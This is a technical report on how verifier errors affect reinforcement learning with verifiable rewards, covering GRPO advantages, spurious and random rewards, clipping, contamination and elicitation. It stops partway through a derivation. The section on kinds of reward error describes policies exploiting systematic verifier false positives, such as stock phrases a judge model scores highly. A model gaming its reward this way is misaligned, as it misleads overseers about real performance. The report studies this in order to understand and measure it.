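# When Reward Errors Start to Matter: Training Length, Task Difficulty and Optimization Pressure in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning

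## How correct and incorrect rewards enter the training of a reasoning model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes the solutions marked right more likely. The name comes from the recipe for Tülu 3, a family of open models, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made the method popular. Most open reasoning models now use it, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies.

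The checks that assign rewards can reject a correct answer because of its notation, pass a program that only works on the tests, or compare an answer against an incorrect answer key. A model can improve even when trained on wrong rewards. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the benchmark MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Experiments of this kind typically last a few hundred training steps, so they leave open whether a model still gains from wrong rewards over thousands of steps, on tasks it cannot yet do, when the training optimizes the reward more strongly. The answer depends a good deal on which mistakes the check makes, so the report first explains how rewards enter training.

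### One training step on one problem

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which comes to 79.637. For each sum, the policy (the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt) generates four responses, called rollouts, which together form a group. Suppose the four final answers are 79.637, 80.637 (a carrying error), 1401.875 (the first two numbers subtracted in the wrong order) and −33.054. The verifier, here a program that extracts the final number and compares it with the answer key, gives the first rollout a reward of 1 and the others 0.

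Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, then converts rewards into advantages by comparing each rollout with its own group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i and G is the number of rollouts in the group. With rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The update raises the log-probability of rollouts with positive advantages and lowers that of rollouts with negative advantages, in proportion to the size of the advantage. All tokens in a response share one advantage, so the update also lowers the probability of a correct first line in a failed solution.

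Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 79.637. A verifier that accepts any answer within 10% of the correct one, a tolerance Egashira and colleagues tested, would wrongly reward a rollout ending in 80.637. An exact verifier would reject a correct rollout if the answer key mistakenly listed 1401.875.

| Final answer | Exact check, right key | 10% tolerance, right key | Exact check, wrong key |
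|---|---|---|---|
| 79.637 | +1.73 | +1.00 | −0.58 |
| 80.637 | −0.58 | +1.00 | −0.58 |
| 1401.875 | −0.58 | −1.00 | +1.73 |
| −33.054 | −0.58 | −1.00 | −0.58 |

In the tolerant case, the verifier's error on one rollout changed all four advantages. The correct solution's advantage fell by about two fifths, the near miss received the same reduced advantage, and the two remaining failures received a larger penalty.

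The rarer rewards are in a group of responses, the more each one affects the update. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) gives the advantage as √((1−p)/p) for a rewarded response and −√(p/(1−p)) for an unrewarded one, where p is the share of responses rewarded. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, in which a single rewarded response has an advantage of 7.9, whether or not the reward was correct. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes such large advantages to division by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all responses to a question are right or nearly all are wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops that division. When all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the training step, so another variant, DAPO, filters out such groups.

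Finally, GRPO uses clipping to limit how much one batch of rollouts can change the policy. An implementation may make several updates on the same batch, and with each one the policy can move further from the one that generated the rollouts. GRPO therefore tracks the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability at sampling time. For a positive advantage, the objective stops improving once the ratio rises above 1 + ε, and for a negative one, it stops once the ratio falls below 1 − ε. If ε is 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage started at probability 0.50, raising its probability above 0.60 doesn't improve the objective further. Clipping doesn't bound how far the policy can move over many batches. If the algorithm makes only one update per batch, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the ratio is still 1 at the update, so clipping has no effect.

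### Kinds of reward error

A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier rewards, and a false negative is a correct response that it does not. Subtracting the rate of false positives among wrong responses (FPR) from the rate of rewards among correct ones (the true-positive rate, TPR) gives Youden's index:

J = TPR − FPR = 1 − FNR − FPR

FNR is the rate of false negatives among correct responses. J is 1 for a perfect verifier, −1 for one that marks every response wrongly, and 0 for one that assigns rewards at random, whatever the probability of a reward, since correct and incorrect responses are then equally likely to be rewarded. Error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected for two verifiers on MATH-500 show how much real verifiers vary. A rule-based verifier had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, so J is about 0.90. A language model had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false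 negatives, so J is about 0.50.

J matters because training compares responses within a group. If errors depend only on whether a response is correct, the expected reward is FPR for a wrong response and FPR + J for a correct one. Subtracting the group mean removes the shared FPR and leaves a difference of J between them. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that under GRPO, the expected advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, so training favours correct responses only if J is positive.

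That derivation depends entirely on its "if" condition. Egashira and colleagues call an error random when, given the correctness of the response, it is independent of both the problem and what the policy wrote. If a verifier makes only random errors, its error rates stay fixed throughout training, whatever the policy does. A systematic error depends on some property of the prompt or the response. The 10% tolerance produces systematic errors because its false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that fall between about 71.7 and 87.6, and that share changes as the policy changes. A J computed before training describes the starting policy's responses and may be badly out of date a hundred steps later.

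Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Rough estimation is one such trigger, and a stock phrase that a judge model scores highly is another. The wrong key in the last column of the table is harder to classify because it rewards a mistake that the policy readily makes, but only on one problem. Gupta and Joshi class wrong labels built from a model's own errors as unexploitable, which seems right in that no general habit of writing earns the reward on other problems. But the policy can still earn it on the affected problem, so such labels need separate treatment from both random errors and triggers.

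When experimenters can run a perfect verifier alongside the faulty one, they record two curves. The verifier reward is the average reward the policy trains on, and the oracle reward is the average a perfect verifier would have given to the same responses. Under random errors, the oracle reward determines the expected verifier reward. With both error rates at 20%, an oracle reward of 0.20 corresponds to a verifier reward of 0.32, and a perfect policy would get a verifier reward of 0.80. Under systematic errors, the two can diverge. Egashira and colleagues use the oracle curve to classify the damage as delay (the curve reaches the level of a run without verifier errors, but late), plateau (it levels off below that run) or collapse (it falls).

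### What holds the policy near its starting point

Many recipes subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The measure of movement is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over responses the policy now writes, of the logarithm of their present probability divided by their probability under the reference. Training then maximizes the expected reward minus β times this divergence. For a given reward r the best possible policy has a closed form, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) made familiar to people who train language models and which *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces back to control theory in the 2000s:

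π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The new probability of response y to prompt x is its starting probability times exp(reward/β), divided by Z(x), the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. A large β leaves the policy close to where it began. As β shrinks, responses without a reward lose nearly all their probability.

The tolerant verifier shows what this does to an error. Suppose that on some sum the starting policy is correct 20% of the time, lands within the 10% margin another 10% of the time, and is far off in the remaining 70%. The formula then gives these optimal policies:

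| β | Correct | Near miss (rewarded) | Far off | KL from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 20% | 10% | 70% | 0 |
| 1 | 36% | 18% | 46% | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 51% | 25% | 24% | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 67% | 33% | 0% | 1.20 |

Correct answers and near misses receive the same reward, so the formula multiplies both by the same factor and their ratio stays at two to one. The verifier reward approaches 1, while the oracle reward can't exceed two thirds. If the verifier instead makes random errors, independently for each response, a correct response has an expected reward J higher than a wrong one, and the formula contains J/β where a perfect verifier would give 1/β. Halving J then has the same effect on the optimum as doubling β, so the optimum still favors correct responses, but less strongly.

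GRPO, however, standardizes rewards before applying the penalty. Mroueh's analysis, which leaves out clipping, gives an optimum of the same exponential form, but the reward gap between a rewarded and an unrewarded response becomes 1/√(p(1−p)) instead of 1, where p is the share of responses that earn a reward. The gap is 2 when half the responses earn a reward and about 10 when one in a hundred does. The same β therefore restrains the policy least when almost none or almost all responses earn a reward.

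### Length, difficulty and pressure as measured quantities

Training length can be measured in steps or in epochs (passes through the training problems). Step counts alone are a poor way to compare studies because they don't show how often problems are repeated. Egashira and colleagues ran 500 steps, each with 64 fresh problems and 256 rollouts, so their models saw 32,000 problems once. Another 500-step run might go through a thousand problems many times. Repetition matters for reward errors because a wrong answer key stays wrong every time the problem is repeated, while an error drawn anew for each response may differ on the next pass.

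In this report, difficulty means the starting pass rate, which is the share of the starting policy's samples on the training tasks that are correct. It therefore depends on both the model and the task. Egashira and colleagues tuned the length of their sums until both of their models started near 0.2 and reached 0.9 with a clean verifier. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k for a problem with pass rate p. At a pass rate of 0.2, pass@4 is 59%, so about 41% of groups of four contain no correct rollout. An average pass rate can mislead, because a mean of 0.2 may also come from a model that always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the rest. In that case, even a perfect verifier gives no gradient.

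High values of k help to separate elicitation, where training makes an existing skill appear more often, from acquisition, where the model gains a skill it could hardly show before. In the model of Rad and colleagues, a problem with a pass rate of exactly zero stays at zero because there is never a correct response for the update to amplify. But the pass rate alone does not determine what a model can learn. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints of the open model OLMo with the same correct rewards. Both checkpoints started at 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic, but the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

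Optimization pressure is the distance the policy has moved from its starting point, measured in KL divergence. That distance is influenced by settings such as the KL penalty coefficient β, the learning rate and the clipping range, and also by the number of training steps when the penalty is weak or absent. Some recipes also change the reference policy during training. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* makes the current policy the new reference at the start of every round, so its penalty (β was 0.04 in the paper's main experiment) slows movement within a round but doesn't limit the total distance across rounds.

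Experiments seldom vary these quantities one at a time. A longer run usually also moves the policy further from the starting model, and harder tasks tend to need longer runs before any effect appears. If an experimenter doubles the number of steps and the damage grows, the cause might be repeated exposure to the same errors or the greater distance from the starting model. Comparing runs at equal KL divergence, or lengthening a run under a penalty strong enough to hold that distance steady, would help separate these causes.

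### Sensitivity to reward correctness

Sensitivity here means the gap in true performance between a clean run and a corrupted run with the same starting model, problems, algorithm and number of steps. For the random rewards of Shao and colleagues, that gap is 7.7 points, the difference between 29.1 and 21.4, even though the model improved a great deal over its starting point.

A small gap can also mean that correct rewards did little to help. The earliest OLMo checkpoints that Mao and colleagues trained barely improved under either correct or random rewards, so they would count as insensitive to reward errors. Results also vary by chance. Across 16 runs from a single checkpoint with random rewards, the mean gain was 4.5 points, but the best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. Comparing one run with correct rewards to one with corrupted rewards therefore gives only weak evidence.

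The gap between a clean run and a corrupted one can be measured in percentage points, as a ratio of error rates, or in extra training steps, and none of these is the single natural choice. If the clean run scores 80% and the corrupted run 60%, and much later they score 98% and 96%, the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 2, but the corrupted model still makes twice as many mistakes. The measures also disagree when tasks differ in difficulty. Scores of 90% and 80% on an easy task are ten points apart, as are scores of 30% and 20% on a hard one, but errors double on the easy task and rise by only a seventh on the hard one. Counting the extra steps the corrupted run needs to reach a given score works well if the run is only delayed, but gives no finite value if it stalls below that score. Whether longer training makes reward errors matter less, or harder tasks make them matter more, can therefore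 depend on the measure used.

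## Wrong rewards that draw out skills the model already has

Random rewards have a J of 0, yet they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B most of the improvement that correct rewards did. The usual explanation is elicitation, meaning that the model could already solve many of the problems and almost any training made it do so more often. If so, the tolerance for wrong rewards should disappear on tasks the model can't yet do. Researchers have tested this in several ways, and they disagree about what random rewards bring out.

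Shao and colleagues trained the model for 300 steps on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. Before training, it scored 49.4% on MATH-500. They changed only the reward rule between runs.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The answer matches the key | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | The answer matches the most common of 64 answers from the starting model | +27.1 |
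| Incorrect | The same, but only on problems where the most common answer is wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | +21.4 |
| Format | The response contains any boxed answer | +13.8 |

They suggest two reasons why incorrect labels help. Many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones, so the reward reinforces largely sound reasoning, and a response can only match a label if it ends in an answer that the checker can extract. Neither reason applies to random rewards, but the model still improved with them, though more slowly, at every nonzero reward probability they tried. At the lowest, 0.001, only about 1.6% of groups contain any reward, or roughly one group per step in batches of 64 problems, and the other groups contribute nothing to the update.

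Other models responded differently. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one, which gave less reliable results. OLMo2 improved substantially only with correct rewards, and the scores of Meta's Llama 3 models mostly stayed flat or fell when the rewards were wrong. The gains also depended on the test. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.2 points from random rewards and 15.3 from correct ones. On the 2025 edition, which appeared after all the models were released, rewards other than the correct ones changed its score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Each edition has only 30 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little.

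Shao and colleagues left the mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper. In the February 2026 revision, they attributed the gains to GRPO's clipping rule.

### Clipping and code-style reasoning

Under random rewards every response has an expected advantage of zero, so without clipping the expected update is zero as well. Clipping upsets this balance. Once the probability ratio that it limits, here called ρ, rises above 1 + ε, only negative advantages still act on the token, and below 1 − ε only positive ones do. Shao and colleagues derive the expected gradient for each case:

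- +μ∇ρ if ρ < 1 − ε
- 0 if 1 − ε ≤ ρ ≤ 1 + ε
- −μ∇ρ if ρ > 1 + ε

Here μ is the probability of a positive advantage times its average size. On average, clipping therefore pulls a token's probability back toward its value at sampling time. Very likely tokens are an exception because their upper limit is above 1, so they can never reach it. With ε at 0.2, a token sampled at probability 0.02 has an upper limit of 0.024 and a lower limit of 0.016, but a token sampled at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02. Clipping never pushes such a token down but still pushes it up, so over many batches the policy concentrates on what it already tended to write.

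Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 solutions contained Python code. The model could not run the code and made up its output. It was right in 60.9% of the solutions with code and 28.0% of those without. Random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to as much as 95.6%. OLMo2-7B wrote no code, so training had no such habit to amplify. A fine-tuned version of OLMo2-7B wrote code in 98% of its solutions but was less accurate with code (21.0%) than without it (40.0%).

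Shao and colleagues also changed the amount of code directly. When they forced Qwen2.5-Math-7B to open each solution by saying it would use Python, its score rose by 15.0 points without any training, while the same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. When they withheld the reward from any response that contained Python, the gain from format rewards disappeared, but the gain from incorrect labels persisted on MATH-500, so code can't be the only habit involved. By a rough calculation, if solutions with and without code had kept their original accuracy, raising the share with code from 65% to 95.6% would have added about 10 points, or around half of the 21.4-point gain. Less repetition may explain part of the rest, since Qwen2.5-Math models often repeat themselves and rewarding them merely for avoiding repetition also raised their scores.

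The code account fits the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B badly. Shao and colleagues found that 39.9% of this model's solutions with code were correct, compared with 61.5% of those without, so more code should have lowered its score. But when Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained it on random rewards in *Mirage or Method?*, its code use on MATH-500 rose from 89.1% to 94.2% and its accuracy rose from 40.8% to 57.5%. Random rewards evidently improved something other than how often the model used code.

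Shao and colleagues tested the role of clipping by removing it, either by deleting it from the loss or by changing batch sizes so that each batch of rollouts received a single update. Averaged over several random seeds, the model showed no meaningful improvement without clipping, whereas runs with clipping improved consistently. However, the runs with changed batch sizes made an eighth as many updates, so they had less opportunity to change. Some runs with clipping deleted from the loss and the number of updates unchanged still reached high accuracy. The derivation predicts no systematic push in those runs, so their success must have come from chance or from a mechanism the derivation leaves out.

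Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that clipping does not cause the gains. They derive an upper bound on how much clipping can change the training objective under random rewards, and conclude that the effect does not provide a meaningful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping lowers the policy's entropy, making its responses less varied, but lower entropy alone doesn't improve accuracy.

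Shao and colleagues also find that clipping concentrates the policy, and they agree that this helps only if the model's most frequent behaviors are good ones. The two groups still disagree about whether this concentration caused the improvement in Qwen2.5-Math. The runs that succeeded without clipping and the results for Qwen2.5-7B are both evidence that it isn't the complete explanation.

### Memorized test problems

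Qwen2.5's training data may also have included MATH-500 problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and reached the correct answer in 53.6%, without being given the full question. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which is newer than Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could not complete any of the problems word for word and answered 2% correctly.

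The results on AIME fit this pattern. Given 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 20% of the 2024 questions and none of the 2025 questions. Wrong rewards helped on the 2024 questions but much less on the 2025 questions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that training on wrong rewards leads Qwen2.5 to retrieve stored answers instead of using general reasoning.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems, called RandomCalculation, to separate memory from mathematical ability. Each problem combines randomly chosen numbers and operations, such as 45² − (94/6)/((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81². They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems with different rewards. Correct rewards gave steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and inverted rewards, which reward only wrong answers, quickly destroyed the model's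 ability. They reason that if mathematical ability explained the earlier gains, random rewards should have helped here too, and conclude that contamination is the main cause.

The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 both in being unseen and in consisting of long calculations with answers such as 6490.42220471333. Qwen2.5 becomes less accurate with every added step, so random rewards might have failed either because the problems were unseen or because the model was bad at them. A better test would use unseen problems that are within the model's ability.

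Wu, Wang and colleagues found such problems in KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning tasks designed to depend little on prior knowledge. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B could complete a single truncated problem from its Operation category, even when given 80% of the text, but both solve many of the problems when given several attempts. Random rewards raised Qwen's score on this category by 26.4 points and Llama's by 8.8. Wrong rewards can therefore help even when the model hasn't memorized the problems, though memorization remains a good reason to distrust the size of the gains on MATH-500.

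### An understated starting score

The 21.4-point gain from 300 steps of training on random rewards is measured from a starting score of 49.4%, which depends heavily on the prompt. Shao and colleagues obtained that score with Qwen's default prompt. Prompts from two other research projects gave 63.2% and 61.6%. A paragraph of Latin placeholder text gave 68.8%, an increase of 19.4 points and almost as much as the training added. Better formatting explains little of this increase, since the checker could extract an answer from 78.9% of responses under the default prompt and 84.1% under the Latin one.

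Wu, Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect with Qwen's chat template, the standard text that marks the turns of a conversation. The base model had not been trained on this template and scored much higher without it. They argue that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning comes from the model getting used to the template. In a critique of such baselines, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat few-shot prompting, which adds a few worked examples to the prompt and involves no training. The chip company Graphcore, in a summary of the paper by Shao and colleagues on its research blog, puts the alleged understatement of the starting score at about 15 points and gives 64.3% as the fairer figure.

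If the correct starting score is 64.3% and the scores after training stay as reported, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 to 6.5 points and the gain from correct rewards from 29.1 to 14.2. Random rewards then deliver less than half of the benefit of correct ones, instead of nearly three quarters. The model trained with random rewards still scores 7.7 points below the one trained with correct rewards, because that difference doesn't depend on the starting score.

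The prompt results are also more direct evidence of elicitation than any training run. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so a model that scores 68.8% with placeholder text in its prompt already had the skills for that score.

### Model strength and identical rollouts

Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to the starting model's accuracy. In a group of 16 responses, a model that is right 90% of the time writes 1.6 wrong ones on average, and a coin flip rewards 0.8 of them. For a model that is right 10% of the time, the coin flip rewards 7.2 wrong responses on average. Random rewards therefore do less damage to a stronger model, which makes an improvement more likely. But the coin flip also withholds the reward from half of the correct responses, so this is a better explanation of why strong models avoid harm than of why they improve.

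Chen and colleagues report gains from random rewards in Llama models and the reasoning model QwQ, as well as in Qwen-Math. These results conflict with other experiments. Wu, Wang and colleagues, for example, found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 5.7 points on MATH-500. The choice of models may explain the conflict. Chen and colleagues included distilled variants, which have learned from the output of stronger models and may already reason well. They also cite Oertell and colleagues (2025), who attribute the reported gains to features of the algorithm and the evaluation, and found that random rewards sometimes made reasoning worse. Gupta and Joshi note that the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models, and regard the question as open.

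In a September 2026 experiment, Mao and colleagues removed one of these differences. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pre-training and one from after another 5 billion tokens of curated and task-focused text, about 0.1% of the text the model had been trained on by then. They had each checkpoint generate a set of responses, assigned random rewards to the responses, and trained both checkpoints on both sets. For each set, both checkpoints therefore received the same responses and rewards. The researchers ran each combination of checkpoint and response set 16 times, with 500 updates per run, and tested the models on synthetic arithmetic problems.

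| Responses written by | Checkpoint trained | Start | Mean gain (points) | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

With the earlier checkpoint's responses, the later checkpoint's mean gain comes almost entirely from one run. That run contributed 66.5 of the 72 points the 16 runs gained in total, so the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average. The other set of responses provides firmer evidence. With those responses, the later checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average, or about 12 without its best run, while the earlier checkpoint gained 2.9.

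The number of wrong responses that happened to earn a reward was the same for both learners, so Chen and colleagues' account can't explain why the learners differed. It may explain why both learned more from the later checkpoint's responses, if those contained fewer errors. Contamination is also a poor explanation, because Mao and colleagues generated the problems synthetically.

In a further experiment, random tokens replaced the training questions, so there was no problem to solve and no correct answer. The prompt still included the instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line. A mid-training checkpoint that started at 20.5% on real problems reached 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When the whole prompt consisted of random tokens, its score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model can't have learned arithmetic from questions that contained none.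 More likely, the instruction prompted it to lay out its reasoning as it would for a real problem, and in some runs the random updates happened to strengthen that behavior. Because 68.5% is the best result of 32 runs, it shows how much skill such training can bring out but isn't an estimate of what a single run would score.

Mao and colleagues say the two checkpoints differ in reachability, which they define as the highest expected performance that a model can attain under a given training procedure and budget. This describes the difference without explaining it, because the only way to measure reachability is to train the model. Still, the experiment shows that whether random rewards are useful depends partly on the weights of the starting model, and that training on a small amount of well-chosen text beforehand can make them useful.

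### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

If wrong rewards elicit existing skills, they should help where a model is already capable and fail where it isn't, whichever model or subject is involved. Wu, Wang and colleagues tested this prediction with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and logic tasks. For each pair of model and task they measured pass@k and checked for contamination with truncated problems. This gave three groups:

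- **Familiar, possibly contaminated:** Qwen on mathematics.
- **Familiar, not contaminated:** both models on the Operation and Counterfactual categories of KOR-Bench.
- **Unfamiliar, not contaminated:** Llama on mathematics, and both models on the remaining logic tasks. These include SynLogic (synthetic puzzles of 35 types), BBH (a collection of multi-step reasoning tasks) and the Cipher category of KOR-Bench.

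They trained each model for 300 steps, on DeepScaleR for the mathematics tests and on the easy version of SynLogic for all the logic tests. The BBH and KOR-Bench scores therefore measure how well training on one set of puzzles carried over to others. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Reward | MATH-500 | SynLogic | BBH | Operation | Cipher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Before training | 40.8 | 1.5 | 45.2 | 27.2 | 4.8 |
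| | Correct | 71.0 | 42.6 | 62.7 | 82.4 | 20.4 |
| | Random | 57.5 | 10.2 | 32.7 | 53.6 | 3.6 |
| | Incorrect | 57.0 | 0.0 | 30.3 | 60.8 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Before training | 32.5 | 0.8 | 38.6 | 60.4 | 8.4 |
| | Correct | 38.6 | 21.0 | 49.1 | 76.0 | 11.6 |
| | Random | 26.8 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 69.2 | 4.4 |
| | Incorrect | 26.4 | 0.8 | 30.2 | 70.0 | 4.4 |

Correct rewards raised every score in the table. Random and incorrect rewards raised scores on familiar tasks, which were MATH-500 for Qwen and Operation for both models. On unfamiliar tasks they mostly had no effect or did harm. The Llama results matter most because they show that Qwen isn't the only model that tolerates wrong rewards. Llama, which did worse on mathematics under random rewards, gained 8.8 points on Operation. It wrote practically no code on that task before or after training, so code-style reasoning can't have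 produced the gain.

One score contradicts the pattern. Random rewards raised Qwen's score on SynLogic, a task it could barely do, from 1.5% to 10.2%. Better formatting doesn't seem to explain the gain, because a separate run that rewarded only the format left the score at 1.5%. The gain may be luck. In the experiments of Mao and colleagues, most random-reward runs from one checkpoint hardly changed the score, but one raised it sharply, so a single run can't show whether its gain is typical. Qwen may also have had some ability on these puzzles that its starting score didn't reflect. The gain is too large to ignore, but one isolated result doesn't overturn the rest of the evidence. Correct rewards gained 41.1 points on the same task, nearly five times as much.

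The sorting of tasks is also questionable. Wu, Wang and colleagues judged familiarity from the pass@k curves and state no cut-off. Qwen's starting score was higher on BBH, which they class as unfamiliar, than on MATH-500, yet its BBH score fell by 12.5 points with random rewards. On the Counterfactual category, which they class as familiar, Qwen fell from 17.2% to 12.8% with incorrect rewards. The BBH decline may also reflect poor transfer as much as unfamiliarity, because the training puzzles differed from the test. The groups predict the direction of most results, but a starting score alone is not enough to tell whether a given model will tolerate wrong rewards.

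### Whether correct rewards teach new skills

The contrast between elicitation and acquisition holds only if correct rewards can teach a model new skills. Shao and colleagues, however, take their results as support for the hypothesis that RLVR only brings out abilities the base model already has, and they cite Yue and colleagues (2025), among others, for the same view. If they are right, even the gains from correct rewards are elicitation, and familiar and unfamiliar tasks differ only in how hard the relevant skill is to bring out.

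Pass@k can help test this. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the trained model shouldn't solve problems that the starting model fails to solve in many attempts. Wu, Zhang and colleagues adopted this idea from Yue and colleagues and used the starting model's pass@16 as a plausible upper limit on what elicitation can achieve. On RandomCalculation, training with correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B above this limit, but training with random or incorrect rewards did not.

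The strength of this evidence depends on k. A model that solves a problem in 2% of its samples has a pass@16 of 28% but a pass@256 of 99%. If training made that solution reliable, the model's accuracy would far exceed its original pass@16 but stay within its original pass@256. Exceeding pass@16 therefore shows only that the skill was rare at the start, not that it was absent.

The SynLogic results are ambiguous for the same reason. Correct rewards raised Qwen from 1.5% to 42.6%, but it could have learned new skills or come to use existing ones more reliably. If Qwen had started with a 1.5% pass rate on every puzzle, it would have solved about 62% of them at least once in 64 attempts, and training would only have had to make those successes common. If all its successes had come from a few puzzles, the trained model must have gained something new. Early in training, the model was close to the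 second case. Wu, Wang and colleagues report that whole batches often contained no correct answer, so they drew a second batch and, when too few useful groups remained, duplicated the ones they had.

Their experiments with single training puzzles show the limits of this training. On a puzzle that Qwen initially solved in 1 of 16 attempts, it reached high accuracy within a few dozen steps. It also improved on other puzzles of the same type, but not on puzzles of other types. On a puzzle that it never solved at the start, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 300 steps, and even the length and variety of its responses hardly changed.

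They also separated the effect of rewarding correct answers from that of penalizing wrong ones. On MATH-500, Qwen reached 70.3% when trained only on its correct responses, 68.7% when trained only on its wrong ones, and 71.0% when trained on both. But on SynLogic, training on correct responses alone raised Qwen from 1.5% to 24.8%, while training on wrong responses alone left it at 1.5%. Llama reached 13.0% with correct responses and fell to zero with wrong ones.

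A likely explanation is that penalizing a response shifts probability to the other responses the model tends to write. Many of these are correct on a familiar task, but nearly all are wrong on an unfamiliar one, so there the model improves only if the verifier rewards the rare correct response. This may also be why reward errors do more harm on unfamiliar tasks, where the model has fewer ways to improve.

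The OLMo checkpoints of Mao and colleagues show the same dependence developing within one model. The earliest checkpoints hardly responded to either correct or random rewards. Correct rewards then became effective while random ones remained weak, and random rewards began to produce large gains only in mid-training. The checkpoints at which only correct rewards were effective are the closest these experiments come to a clear case of a model that needs correct rewards. But Mao and colleagues think that even at this stage the model has the relevant knowledge and can't yet draw on it readily. On that interpretation, correct rewards still draw out existing skills, including some that random rewards can't.

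The claim that acquisition needs correct rewards therefore holds in a narrower form. When a model seldom succeeds at a task, rewards that carry no information about correctness rarely help it, while correct rewards often help a great deal. This is true whether the result is called a new skill or a rare one made common. These experiments don't show that the rewards must be free of errors, because they didn't test a verifier that is right most of the time. Their random rewards have a J of 0, and their incorrect and inverted rewards favor wrong answers. A verifier with 20% false positives and 20% false negatives still has a J of 0.6 and would reward most of the rare successes that a model needs to learn an unfamiliar task.

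The runs were also short, with the main comparisons lasting 300 to 500 steps. Shao and colleagues limit the elicitation hypothesis to the amount of computation that open-source training projects typically use. They recommend including runs with wrong rewards as controls. If a new training method beats such a control only slightly, its gains may come from habits the model already had.

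## Random reward errors and the length of training

When a verifier's errors are random and its J is above zero, training should still move toward correct answers, but more slowly. Rad and colleagues derived an equation for this slowdown and concluded that random errors change how fast a model learns but not where it ends up. Experimental support is mixed. One group measured a loss of under 4 points after flipping 40% of the rewards, while another measured a loss of almost 31 points at error rates of 40% and 50%.

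### How the share of wrong responses changes

The derivation follows one problem. Let p be the share of the policy's responses that are wrong, so the pass rate is 1 − p. Rad and colleagues first reduce the policy to a choice between a correct and a wrong response. A single number z, the log-odds of a wrong response, controls that choice.

1. Each sampled response moves z by its advantage times the derivative of its log-probability with respect to z. That derivative is 1 − p for a wrong response and −p for a correct one.
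2. Wrong responses occur with probability p and correct ones with probability 1 − p. Averaging over both gives an expected change in z proportional to −p(1 − p) times the difference between the expected advantages of correct and wrong responses.
3. Under random errors, that difference is J/σ(p), where σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards. The share of responses that earn a reward is q = (1 − FNR) − Jp, and σ(p) = √(q(1 − q)).
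4. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, which adds a second factor of p(1 − p).

Together these steps give the law of motion, with η for the learning rate and t for the number of steps:

dp/dt = −η · J/σ(p) · p²(1 − p)²

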